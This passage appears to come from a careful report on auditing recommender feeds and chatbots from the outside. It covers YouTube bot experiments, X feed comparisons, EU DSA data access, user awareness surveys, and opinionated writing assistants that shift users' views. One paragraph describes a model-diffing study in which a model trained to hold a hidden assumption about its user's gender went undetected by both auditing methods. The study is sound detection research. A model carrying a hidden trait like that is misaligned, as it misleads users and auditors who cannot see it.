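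It is harder to say whether these features represent an unjustified assumption. In the 2026 experiments, lowering the popularity features reduced accuracy sooner and more sharply than raising the features for obscure items. Popularity may carry real information, since people often watch a popular film because it is good, or a feedback loop may have made the test favour popular items. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. The results from the invented users don't resolve the question either, because popular and obscure films also differ in age, genre and budget, and a feature that separates the two groups may respond to any of these differences.

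The same approach can find assumptions about gender. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a matrix factorisation model on Amazon fashion purchases, without any product categories, and split the 20 numbers it learned for each item into 50 features. Some features corresponded to women's products, and adjusting them changed how many men's and women's items the model recommended while leaving most of each list intact. This shows that the model can sort products by gender without a gender label, but not whether it is wrong about a particular shopper.

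### What a user's numbers contain

Researchers at Amazon have tested whether such features correspond to anything real. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026), Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues treat a user's list of numbers $u$ as a mixture of a few patterns of behaviour,

$$u\approx\sum_k w_k d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the direction for a pattern such as "dog lover" and $w_k$ is its share of the user's behaviour. They had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented shoppers from 75 known patterns, so they could check the answers. Using the numbers from a modern recommender trained on those histories, the autoencoder found 73 of the 75 directions. It was less successful at working out each shopper's mixture, where its average similarity to the true weights was 0.58. The best possible linear method would have reached 0.78.

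On real data, simpler methods sometimes did as well as the autoencoder. The researchers had a language model name each feature, then used the names to search for audiences among MovieLens users, such as fans of a certain kind of film. K-Means, which groups users around typical examples, ranked the audiences about as well, but the autoencoder gave more varied descriptions and covered more of each audience.

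A finding from language models also raises doubts about the method. According to Kozaczuk and colleagues, earlier work found that autoencoders with random, frozen feature directions can match fully trained ones. In their own synthetic test, a mostly frozen version did about as well as a fully trained one only when the users' lists of numbers were very short, and they didn't repeat the comparison on real data.

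The real purchase records came with a survey of life events. Shoppers whom the autoencoder ranked highest for having had a baby or moved house were 5.3 times as likely as average to have reported the event. This helps an auditor who wants to know what a system can infer about people, but the researchers acknowledge that it also makes it easier for anyone holding the data to look up sensitive facts about them. The ranking is far from certain for any individual (AUC 0.715), so a "new parent" feature may be active for a grandmother buying presents.

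### Comparing models without looking inside

Sparse autoencoders can also help compare two versions of a language model, for example to see what an update changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this approach against a much simpler one in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). In the simpler method, a language model reads pairs of responses and summarises recurring differences. They collected responses to 1,000 real chatbot requests and checked each proposed difference on 500 new ones.

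The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simple one usually described the differences more helpfully. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simple method detected that it used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method detected more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the simple method detected that another model had learned to give shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 496.

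Neither method examined the activations of the models being compared, because the autoencoder was attached to a third model that processed their responses. The result therefore doesn't show that reading the text is as good as reading a model's internals. This limit mattered in the hardest test, where one model had been trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed the assumption and instead detected shorter answers and occasional garbled text. Few of the 1,000 requests were ones where an assumption about gender would be likely to affect the answer, and even those answers seldom showed it.

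Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations might have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this. Someone could probe for it only if they had thought to ask about gender and had examples to train the probe on. And the companies behind many widely used models don't release the weights. Vankadaru and DuTell could trace evidence from the image through eleven open models, but for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon they could only change the pictures and compare the answers.

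## Auditing live systems from outside

Most auditors of live platforms have to work from outputs alone. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one team had read source code, and that team wasn't studying a recommender.

An outside auditor can run test accounts, called *sock puppets*, collect data that users donate, or compare a ranked feed with an unranked one. These designs and two experimental versions of the feed comparison hold different factors fixed.

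| Design | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | The account's history, because a script controls it | One detail of the profile, or the rule for choosing the next item |
| Donated data | Nothing, since people use the service as usual | Users, choices and recommendations, all at once |
| Both feeds of one user | The user, the moment and the accounts she follows | Which posts appear, and in what order |
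| Random assignment to a feed | The mix of users in each group, on average | The feed that each group uses for weeks |
| Re-ranking in the browser | The posts that the platform sends | Their order |

Neither donated viewing records nor simple test accounts are enough on their own to show how a recommender affects what people watch. The records omit what the platform offered, and a bot that always clicks the top recommendation shows where the recommendations lead but not what a person would have watched without them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism of bot audits, that a slanted feed doesn't prove the algorithm amplified anything because algorithms reflect preferences learned from many users.

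### Replaying a real viewer's choices

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. They sampled 24,871 histories of 120 videos each from the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and classified videos more than two standard deviations to the right of the average as far-right.

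For each viewer they selected, four logged-in bots watched her first 60 videos in order, so YouTube had the same record for all four. For the next 60 videos the bots behaved differently:

- The control bot went on replaying the viewer's own choices.
- The "up next" bot always took the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked one of the top 30 sidebar videos.
- The "random homepage" bot picked one of the top 15 homepage videos.

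The study then defines preference as a difference between average scores:

$$\hat y^{\text{pref}}=y^{\text{expr}}-y^{\text{alg}}.$$

Here $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the value for the control bot and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is the value for a bot that follows a rule. If the control bot averaged 0.20 and the "up next" bot averaged 0.05, the viewer's preference for partisan content beyond what YouTube recommended would be 0.15.

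The final sample of 125 viewers included 32 centrists and 93 far-right viewers, whom the researchers divided into low (35), medium (41) and high (17) groups. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the full set, so a random draw of 125 would have contained one or two far-right viewers. The researchers grouped viewers using only their first 60 videos, so later viewing did not influence who was selected. With repeats, the experiment produced 1,304 runs.

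For centrists, all four bots watched fairly neutral videos, with small differences between them. For far-right viewers, the three rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the control bot, and the gap was larger for more partisan viewers. In a regression, each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap, so 20 of them added about 0.05, more than half a standard deviation. The pattern was similar for far-left viewers, and for the 17 viewers in the high group when the bots also subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

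The researchers also cite the regression's intercepts, between 0.016 and 0.047, as evidence that recommendations have a moderating effect. But each intercept is the predicted gap for someone who had watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first phase. Such a viewer is not typical, so the comparison by type of viewer is better evidence.

Earlier work had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more partisan content. YouTube overreacting to these short bursts doesn't explain the increase by itself, because after bursts of three or four far-right videos, the control bot watched more partisan content than the bots following any of the three rules.

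In a second experiment, bots replayed 30 or 120 videos from the history of each of 44 far-right viewers and then switched to a centrist's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 centrist videos, however long the far-right history was. The homepage still showed a few after 90 centrist videos, and it changed more slowly after a longer far-right history. An auditor who recorded only the sidebar would underestimate how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations.

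### What the bots assume

The subtraction isolates preference only if recommendations didn't influence the viewer's recorded choices. She made those choices on YouTube with recommendations on the screen, so algorithmic confounding affects these records too. Suppose the sidebar introduced her to a far-right channel and she searched for it every week afterwards. Because the control bot replays her choices, every later visit would be counted as preference. The study therefore can't show how people acquired their tastes.

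Real viewers also don't follow the bots' rules. A person looking for far-right videos might choose the only one among 30 in the sidebar, whereas a bot choosing at random would pick it once in 30 tries. The recommender could therefore help committed viewers find extreme content even though passive viewers drift away from it.

A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more moderate politics. The scores came from a set covering about 7.5 million channels, presumably including many with no political content, so a cooking video could lower the average as much as a centrist news report. About a fifth of the videos had no score, though filling in the missing scores didn't change the findings.

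The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and ran the bots in early 2023, using histories from the previous two years. They accept that a slower experiment might give different results, and that the findings don't apply to YouTube before it changed its algorithm in 2019.

The evidence from Hosseinmardi and colleagues suggests that heavily partisan viewers would have seen milder videos in 2023 if they had passively followed YouTube's recommendations than they saw by choosing for themselves. This is a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that users' preferences mainly determine what they experience.

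### Ranked and unranked feeds on X

X users can switch between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which lists posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Twitter, as X was then called, compared the two in its own study by randomly giving about 2 million users a chronological feed. It found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

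For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their feeds, so the feeds could be compared directly for the same person.

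| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The ranked feed clearly favours popular posts and shows far fewer from news organisations. But a chronological feed gives the most space to accounts that post most often, so it isn't neutral. If news organisations post more than other accounts, some of the fall from 26.7% to 11.3% comes from removing that advantage. The ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing posts from the effect of ordering them.

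The effect on opinions depended on which feed people had been using. Among chronological-feed users, switching to the ranked feed moved a combined index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Among ranked-feed users, switching to the chronological feed changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

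Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The researchers acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in unmeasured ways.

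Before the study, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, so earlier recommendations had probably influenced whom they followed. Comparing their two feeds shows what ranking adds now, but not how past ranking influenced which accounts appear in the "unranked" feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model with a similar restriction. Its chronological feed shows users only accounts they have already retweeted, so removing the algorithm can redistribute their attention but can't undo their earlier discovery of those accounts.

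### Experiments with the researchers' own rankings

Researchers can study the effect of order alone by using a browser extension to rearrange the posts a platform has selected. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes several such experiments, including one that re-ranked feeds to reduce partisan animosity and another that let users sort posts by 78 values, such as wisdom. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on X that affected people's hostility towards the other party. These experiments show how reordering a feed can affect people, but not why the platform chose its original order.

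Researchers can run their own recommender on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone publish a feed for others to use. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers whose operators can randomly assign different algorithms to different users. They control the ranking and can record it, which solves the access problem. But users of an academic feed on Bluesky may not be typical of users elsewhere, and the results concern the researchers' recommender, not a commercial one.

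### Recognising a recommender from behaviour

Sometimes an auditor has only a record of what users did. Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, tried to identify the recommender from such a record without seeing any recommendations. They train a separate model of user behaviour under each candidate recommender $R$, then compare how well the models predict interactions they haven't seen. The measure is

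$$L=-\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i,R),$$

where $x_i$ is a pair of users, $y_i$ records whether they interacted, and $\theta$ holds the trained settings. The candidate with the lowest loss is the best explanation.

Suppose three interactions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 if the platform recommends whatever is popular, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 if it recommends by topic. The losses, which are the summed negative log probabilities, are 2.30 and 4.61, so the popularity recommender fits the record better.

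Guidotti and colleagues tested this on academic co-authorship records, as a stand-in for a social network. They first trained a user model meant to depend as little as possible on any recommendations the real authors had received. They used it to simulate behaviour under several known conditions, including no recommender, recommendations of the most-cited or otherwise popular papers, popular papers filtered by topic, and a standard collaborative-filtering system. They then trained new models on each simulated dataset under every candidate.

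In most cases, the recommender that produced the data gave the best fit. The only exception was a comparison model that used information about future collaborations, which no real recommender would have. The paper describes recognition accuracy as high but gives no figures.

The test is much easier than identifying a live platform's recommender. The correct answer was always among the candidates, and the simulated users came from a model the researchers had built. In some simulations with poor results, the researchers also supplied the actual number of co-authors to improve the predictions. On a real platform, a candidate could fit best because it matches users' tastes, or because it is the least wrong of several wrong candidates. The method may help narrow the possibilities, but it can't yet identify which recommender a company uses.

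### Why a blank chat session can mislead

Auditors of chatbots usually send questions through a programming interface (API), with no user history. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared answers obtained this way with answers from the accounts of 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users. Each group had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men in the United States. The participants pasted 13 questions into their own accounts and returned the answers. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. The other four came from tests of knowledge and ethics.

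For each recommendation question, the researchers measured the variety in 100 answers in three ways. The table gives the limits of each measure:

| Measure | Every answer lists the same five options | No option appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different options | 5 | 500 |
| Average share of answers containing each of the five most common options | 100% | 1% |
| Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$ | 1.61 | 6.21 |

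Here $p_j$ is an option's share of all the recommendations. Answers were more varied in real accounts than in blank sessions on all nine questions and all three measures. When the question was which companies the user might like, Tesla came up 93% of the time in blank sessions and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts. Someone auditing the blank sessions for favouritism towards Tesla would greatly overestimate how often these users saw it.

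The comparison doesn't prove that users' histories caused the variety. A chat app can add its own instructions, location data or search results, and the study had no empty control accounts in the same apps. The researchers also didn't ask the same user a question repeatedly, which would have separated differences between users from random variation. About half of the people who started the survey dropped out. In 4 of the 32 usable chat links that the researchers checked, the participant had asked the question in an existing conversation.

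Simulated users allow a cleaner comparison with the blank sessions because both use the same API. The researchers gave the models either a random person's past conversation, past conversations related to the question, or an invented profile, such as a retired grandparent of eight. The invented profiles tended to produce the most variety, often more than the real accounts. So information about a user can change the recommendations, but the model may infer a stereotype from "retired" rather than this person's taste.

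Personal information also affected factual answers. On 514 knowledge questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any blank session. Recommenders in the earlier tests likewise did worse with irrelevant information than with none. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with random conversations added gave at least one answer that it hadn't given in ten blank sessions. That figure needs a baseline, because new answers can also appear by chance. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, there is a 24% chance that the answer will be missing from the first set of ten answers and appear in a second, even with no history.

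The models are old, so the exact rates matter less than the design problem, which is that a blank session doesn't test the version of the service that people with long histories use. An auditor should repeat the same question within each account, then swap the accounts' histories while keeping the app the same.

### What EU law now provides

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some access that they would otherwise have to improvise. Bekavac and Mayer summarise the main provisions:

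- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling.
- Article 40(4) lets approved researchers obtain non-public data for studying *systemic risks*, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

A platform or search engine is "very large" if it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, says ChatGPT was listed as a search engine because it has search functions and there is no separate category for large AI services. The designation gives researchers a legal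 route to data about a chatbot, but they still have to connect their request to a systemic risk. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, confirms in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that access is for research into systemic risks and into whether platforms' countermeasures work.

Article 38 comes close to giving every user an input removal test, since she can switch profiling off and compare the two feeds. The European Data Protection Board says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should present the options equally, avoid steering users towards profiling, and stop collecting data for a user's profile while she has profiling switched off. But the two options may differ in more than their use of her history, so a difference between the feeds doesn't show that her history caused it.

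Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and reports from independent auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe these documents in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* as legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and have built a searchable library of them. The legal duties don't guarantee that researchers get access to data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned this access.

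In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announced a preliminary finding against the design of TikTok's recommender for creating a "rabbit hole effect". Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports the Commission's concern that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. TikTok can still contest the finding. The alleged harm comes from following a user's signals, so proving that a feed responds to its user wouldn't show that it is safe.

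### What published code leaves out

X publishes much of its ranking code voluntarily, beyond what the DSA requires. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the version that X last updated in September 2025. They sorted its components by how much an outsider could inspect:

| Class | What the code reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Removing posts more than 48 hours old |
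| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not its live values | Lowering the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to a model or service that X hasn't released | The model that predicts likes and replies |
| Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to appear |

They found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release. Several involve Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality. The code shows which filters use the labels, but not the instructions given to Grok or the definitions of "spam" and "low quality". Publishing the instructions would only partly solve this, because Grok might label the same post differently if an auditor ran it again.

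Published code can also mislead an auditor because some of it no longer runs. In 2023 X multiplied the scores of paying, verified authors by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. By 2025 those boosts were gone or remained only in unused code. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to missing settings in code that the current feed doesn't use. Without checking which code was in use, they would have reported these as gaps in the live system.

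X has since published a rewritten system. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the January release followed Elon Musk's promise to publish the code and update it every four weeks. In May, X added a small trained model and a program that runs the whole process from finding posts to ranking them. Outsiders can therefore give this model different user histories and compare the rankings. But the model has only two layers, and X calls it a "mini" version, so its rankings may not match those of the live system. The documentation still gives no values for the weights that combine the predicted reactions. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

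### Which questions need internal access

An audit's question determines how much access it needs:

| Question | What outsiders can establish | What requires internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Does this user's history affect the output? | Yes or no, for the histories they test, by swapping histories and repeating each run | Which step in the system used the history |
| Does ranking increase a type of content? | The difference between a user's ranked and unranked feeds | Whether it comes from the choice of posts, the model or the weights |
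| Does a feed change people's opinions? | The average effect, through random assignment | Which ranking rule produced it |
| Does a recommendation reflect a user's own taste? | Very little from viewing records alone | Logs of what the platform showed, with the probability of each showing |

In 2023, for example, X's ranked feed contained a larger share of conservative posts than its chronological feed. Outsiders could measure that difference but could not determine its cause. With the live model, its weights and a log of candidate posts, an auditor could change one component at a time and rerank the same posts. If the model predicted more likes for conservative posts, a feedback loop could be the reason, so the auditor would also need data on how users reacted to posts that X had shown at random.

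## What users notice without help

Ordinary users judge a feed or an answer by what is on the screen. Unlike auditors, they don't rerank posts or swap histories, and without a comparison case they can easily mistake something the system chose for a fact about the world.

### Friends who seemed to have gone quiet

*I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) is an early study of this mistake. The researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users from around Champaign, Illinois. Facebook's News Feed showed each user only a selection of her friends' posts, but 25 of the 40 (62.5%) believed that it showed everything. When asked whether a hypothetical friend's public post would appear in their feeds, these 25 said yes. They attributed missed posts to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

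The researchers had built a program, FeedVis, that showed participants which of their friends' posts Facebook had hidden. One column listed the posts Facebook had put in the participant's feed. A much longer column beside it listed everything her friends had posted over up to a week, with the hidden posts on a white background. Another view sorted her friends by the share of their posts that had reached her.

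Eleven of the 25 participants discovered that they had misjudged friends who never appeared in their feeds. Seven had assumed these friends didn't post, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Others had drawn conclusions about the friendship itself. The study's title comes from a participant who had never seen anything from one friend and had decided they weren't close.

A made-up example shows the error. Suppose 50 of a user's 100 friends posted this week, and the feed hid everything from 20 of those 50. She sees nothing from 70 friends, 20 of whom posted. If she knows about the filter, she should put the chance that any one of those 70 posted at 29%, but if she thinks the feed shows everything, she will put it at zero.

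People can also misread what the feed does show. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on users who blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures. The feed showed the pictures often because they were popular with other users.

Of the 15 participants who already knew about the filter, 12 had worked it out by comparing how often different friends appeared. One had about 900 friends and seemed to see posts from only 30. Seven reasoned that Facebook held too much material to show it all. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and Facebook gave such managers a count of the people each post had reached. Participants who had been members longer or had more friends were not noticeably more likely to know. With 40 people and no control group, the study can't show what causes awareness, but some participants had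 evidently looked at a filtered feed for years without noticing the filter.

After seeing the hidden posts, more than half of the participants came to appreciate the filtering, since many of those posts were things like birthday greetings between other people. When allowed to rearrange the results, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the sample posts. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One felt less snubbed when a post got no response.

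### What later surveys found

The 62.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many Facebook users were unaware in 2015, because the sample of 40 wasn't random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Larger surveys have since covered related questions.

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American adults on Facebook said they didn't understand well why certain posts appeared in their feeds (Meyer, 2018, *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress*). In an August 2020 survey of 1,010 American adults, 58% knew that an algorithm picks the news stories Facebook shows people, while 22.6% thought journalists employed by Facebook picked them (Nieman Lab, 2021). The share who knew an algorithm picks the stories was 68.9% among people aged 18 to 29 and 41.5% among those aged 60 and over.

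The newest figures are from Europe. Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over, and 40% said they don't understand how social media algorithms work. Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* summarises a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, in which 42% said they don't notice that algorithms shape their feeds.

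The surveys variously covered whether people know that an algorithm exists, understand it, or notice it at work, so these numbers don't form a trend. Someone can know that Facebook filters posts and still feel hurt when a friend's posts stop appearing. Surveys also record what people believe they understand, so a person who wrongly thinks journalists choose the stories in her feed might say she understands it very well.

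A recent study repeated part of the FeedVis comparison. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults compared a feed designed to maximise engagement with feeds they had curated themselves. They concluded that the engagement feed promoted provocative posts even when people didn't want to see them. One participant observed that informative posts sank to the bottom because they attract less engagement. Participants were generally more satisfied with the curated feeds, although people may also like a feed better because they made it.

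### Skewed training pictures

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), researchers at Penn State and Oregon State University tested whether people can spot a likely source of bias in a system's training data. Their three experiments, with 769 participants in total, used a prototype that classified facial expressions. Participants saw examples of the faces used to train it.

In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces for both emotions. The third added the reverse of each pattern and a balanced set, and had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

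Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias when asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. They typically began to notice it only when the system performed unequally, for example by classifying white people's expressions correctly and Black people's wrongly.

Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than white participants to report bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. A set in which every happy face was Black and every sad face was white drew less suspicion, although it had the same statistical fault. Because the reports depended on which faces were unhappy, they didn't reflect a general distrust of the system or a general ability to detect skewed data.

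But a skewed sample doesn't by itself show that a system is biased. Suppose every happy training face is white and every sad one is Black. The system could learn to look at the mouth or at skin colour, and either rule would fit the training pictures perfectly:

| Rule the system learned | Happy white faces and sad Black faces | Happy Black faces and sad white faces |
|---|---|---|
| An upturned mouth means happy | All correct | All correct |
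| White skin means happy | All correct | All wrong |

The first system treats both groups equally despite its training data. A participant could reasonably have noticed the skew in that data and still thought the system might be fair, but the question would have counted her among those who saw no bias. A question about equal treatment can't separate people who missed the link between race and emotion in the pictures from people who saw it and drew no conclusion. S. Shyam Sundar, the senior researcher, says that people failed to recognise the link. He may be right, but the answers to this question can't show it.

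Judging a system by its performance is also sensible, as long as the test includes the cases in the right-hand column. A user who tries only happy white faces and sad Black faces will see a perfect score from a system that relies entirely on race. Noticing the skew is useful because she then knows to try happy Black faces and sad white faces.

In an experiment with 597 participants, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, increased participants' trust and their expectations of fairness. But a dataset's diversity doesn't by itself determine whether a system treats people equally.

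### What a model can infer about the writer

A chatbot's assumptions about a user are harder to see than a feed, because the chatbot may never state them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can predict what a language model could infer about someone from ordinary text. ("PII" is personally identifiable information, such as a name or phone number.) Each of 240 Americans read four short comments from a set of 32 model-generated ones and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes: age, sex, education, income, occupation, relationship status, location and place of birth.

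In one comment, the writer mentions turning 30 and adds that "folks respected me driving them around more". The hidden attribute was occupation, and the answer was taxi driver.

Participants rated the correct attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time on average. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. The researchers compare the average with the 40% expected from picking at random, since "likely" and "very likely" were two of the five possible answers. That benchmark isn't very informative, because anyone who answered "likely" every time would score 100%.

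The study's second score is better. It gives half its weight to the correct attribute and half to ruling out the other seven:

$$\text{score}=\frac12\left(\text{correct attribute chosen}+\frac{\text{others ruled out}}{7}\right).$$

Someone who ignores the text and never picks the middle answer will average 0.5 on this measure, regardless of how often they answer "likely". Participants averaged 0.58, so they had only a slight ability to tell the attributes apart. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

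The scoring was also somewhat harsh because it counted only one attribute per comment as inferable. A participant who thought the taxi driver's comment revealed the writer's age would have lost marks, even though the comment gives the age. This may help explain why age was the most common wrong choice when the correct answer was occupation, a pattern that puzzled the researchers.

After learning the correct attribute, participants tried to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% for ChatGPT with a simple prompt. Rescriber, a tool that looks for personal details and replaces or generalises them, had a 24% success rate with its better method, counting only comments where it found something to change.

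Many people changed the wording but left the clue in place. One changed "driving them around" to giving people rides, which still suggested a driver, while ChatGPT removed the driving altogether. ChatGPT did worse with a comment about the ghost at the Residenz, a palace in Munich. It wrote "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so the city could still be inferred. One participant succeeded by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man.

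In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and worked 37% of the time. Replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time, and deleting it worked 63% of the time. These rates overstate how often rewrites succeed, because the researchers had aimed for equal numbers of effective and ineffective rewrites, but the ranking is plausible. Adding ambiguity had the highest success rate, 71%, but only about 14 rewrites used it.

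Participants knew the study was about privacy, which probably made them more alert than usual. They also had to rewrite without learning whether the new version worked. Someone worried about a real message could ask a chatbot what it can infer from the text before and after a change, though this would mean sending it the original.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

An assistant that offers to finish a sentence also influences which ideas the writer considers. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest wrote with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested did so.

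People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Few writers noticed the slant:

| What participants reported | Assistant agreed with the writer | Assistant disagreed with the writer |
|---|---|---|
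| The suggestions weren't balanced | 10% | 30% |
| The assistant inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

The split between the columns is approximate because the researchers asked about earlier views only after the writing task, which had already shifted some answers. Still, the first row makes sense if people compare suggestions with their own opinions, noticing those that contradict them and taking those that match as common sense. If so, users are least likely to notice the assumptions they share with a system.

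Writers who denied any influence may have been right, since a rise from 35% to 45% could come from one person in ten changing her answer. The experiment establishes an average effect by comparing groups, but no writer can know what she would have written alone.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, replaying each session as they talked. Most felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One denied being influenced, reasoning that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Each suggestion may have been reasonable, but the writers had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

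The team also analysed 1,291 writing sessions. A critical assistant mostly raised topics such as addiction and bullying, and a favourable one raised global connections. The essays shifted towards the same topics. Seeing suggestions on a topic predicted its presence in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly. In interviews, some people described rejecting a suggestion and then writing a reply to it, which may be one reason.

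A later pair of experiments with 2,582 people provides better evidence that opinions change, because participants in the second gave their opinions weeks before the writing task (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Attitudes shifted towards the position the AI's suggestions favoured on topics including the death penalty and fracking, but not in the control group. In the first experiment, on standardised tests, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

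Most participants again called the assistant reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. A warning doesn't supply the arguments that the biased suggestions leave out.

The assistants in these experiments were deliberately one-sided, so the size of the effects doesn't carry over to ordinary products. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what readers conclude about the writer. They had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were which. Writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more socially privileged when they used AI. Much like the Facebook users, the readers mistakenly attributed to a person something a system had contributed.

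Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. They may have decided that the better prose outweighed the distortions.

### Confidence in an answer

When a chatbot answers a factual question, the user has to judge from the wording whether to believe the answer. The model's probabilities contain useful information about this, but a chat window doesn't normally display them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches the user.

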